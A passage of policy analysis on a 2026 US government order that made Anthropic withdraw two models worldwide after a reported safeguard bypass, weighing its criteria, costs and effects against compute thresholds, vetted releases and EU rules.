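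So the criterion was apparently a reported bypass, not training compute or observed harm. The lack of a public test also made it hard to rule out other motives. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts that Anthropic had been disputing contract terms with the administration since February, because those terms barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. An earlier rule would have required export licences for the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. The threshold was a poor measure of danger, but a company could at least have known in advance whether the rule applied.

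Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of so many users, so it withdrew both models worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Everyone lost access for 19 days, until 1 July, including Americans, whom the order didn't cover, and anyone using the models to repair software or study disease. Nationality is also a weak proxy for intent, since the order would have let an American criminal, but not a French hospital, use the models.

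The harm that the order prevented is much harder to establish. Anthropic said that other models had similar weaknesses, though it had an obvious interest in saying this. If it was right, attackers could have switched to one of those models. The order may at least have sped up the repair Anthropic made before restoring its own models. But it also gave foreign customers a reason not to depend on American AI, a risk that Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) emphasises.

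Two weeks after the order, OpenAI confirmed that it would initially release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls the resulting system "voluntary" in name only. The think tank reports that the government now describes the affected models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today’s most advanced models".

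That description keeps up with technology better than a fixed number of operations, but it covers every leading model, dangerous or not, so officials still have to decide which ones to hold back. The European Commission can also single out models below its compute threshold, but the law lists what it must consider, including a model's capabilities and number of users. Developers can read that list before they start training.
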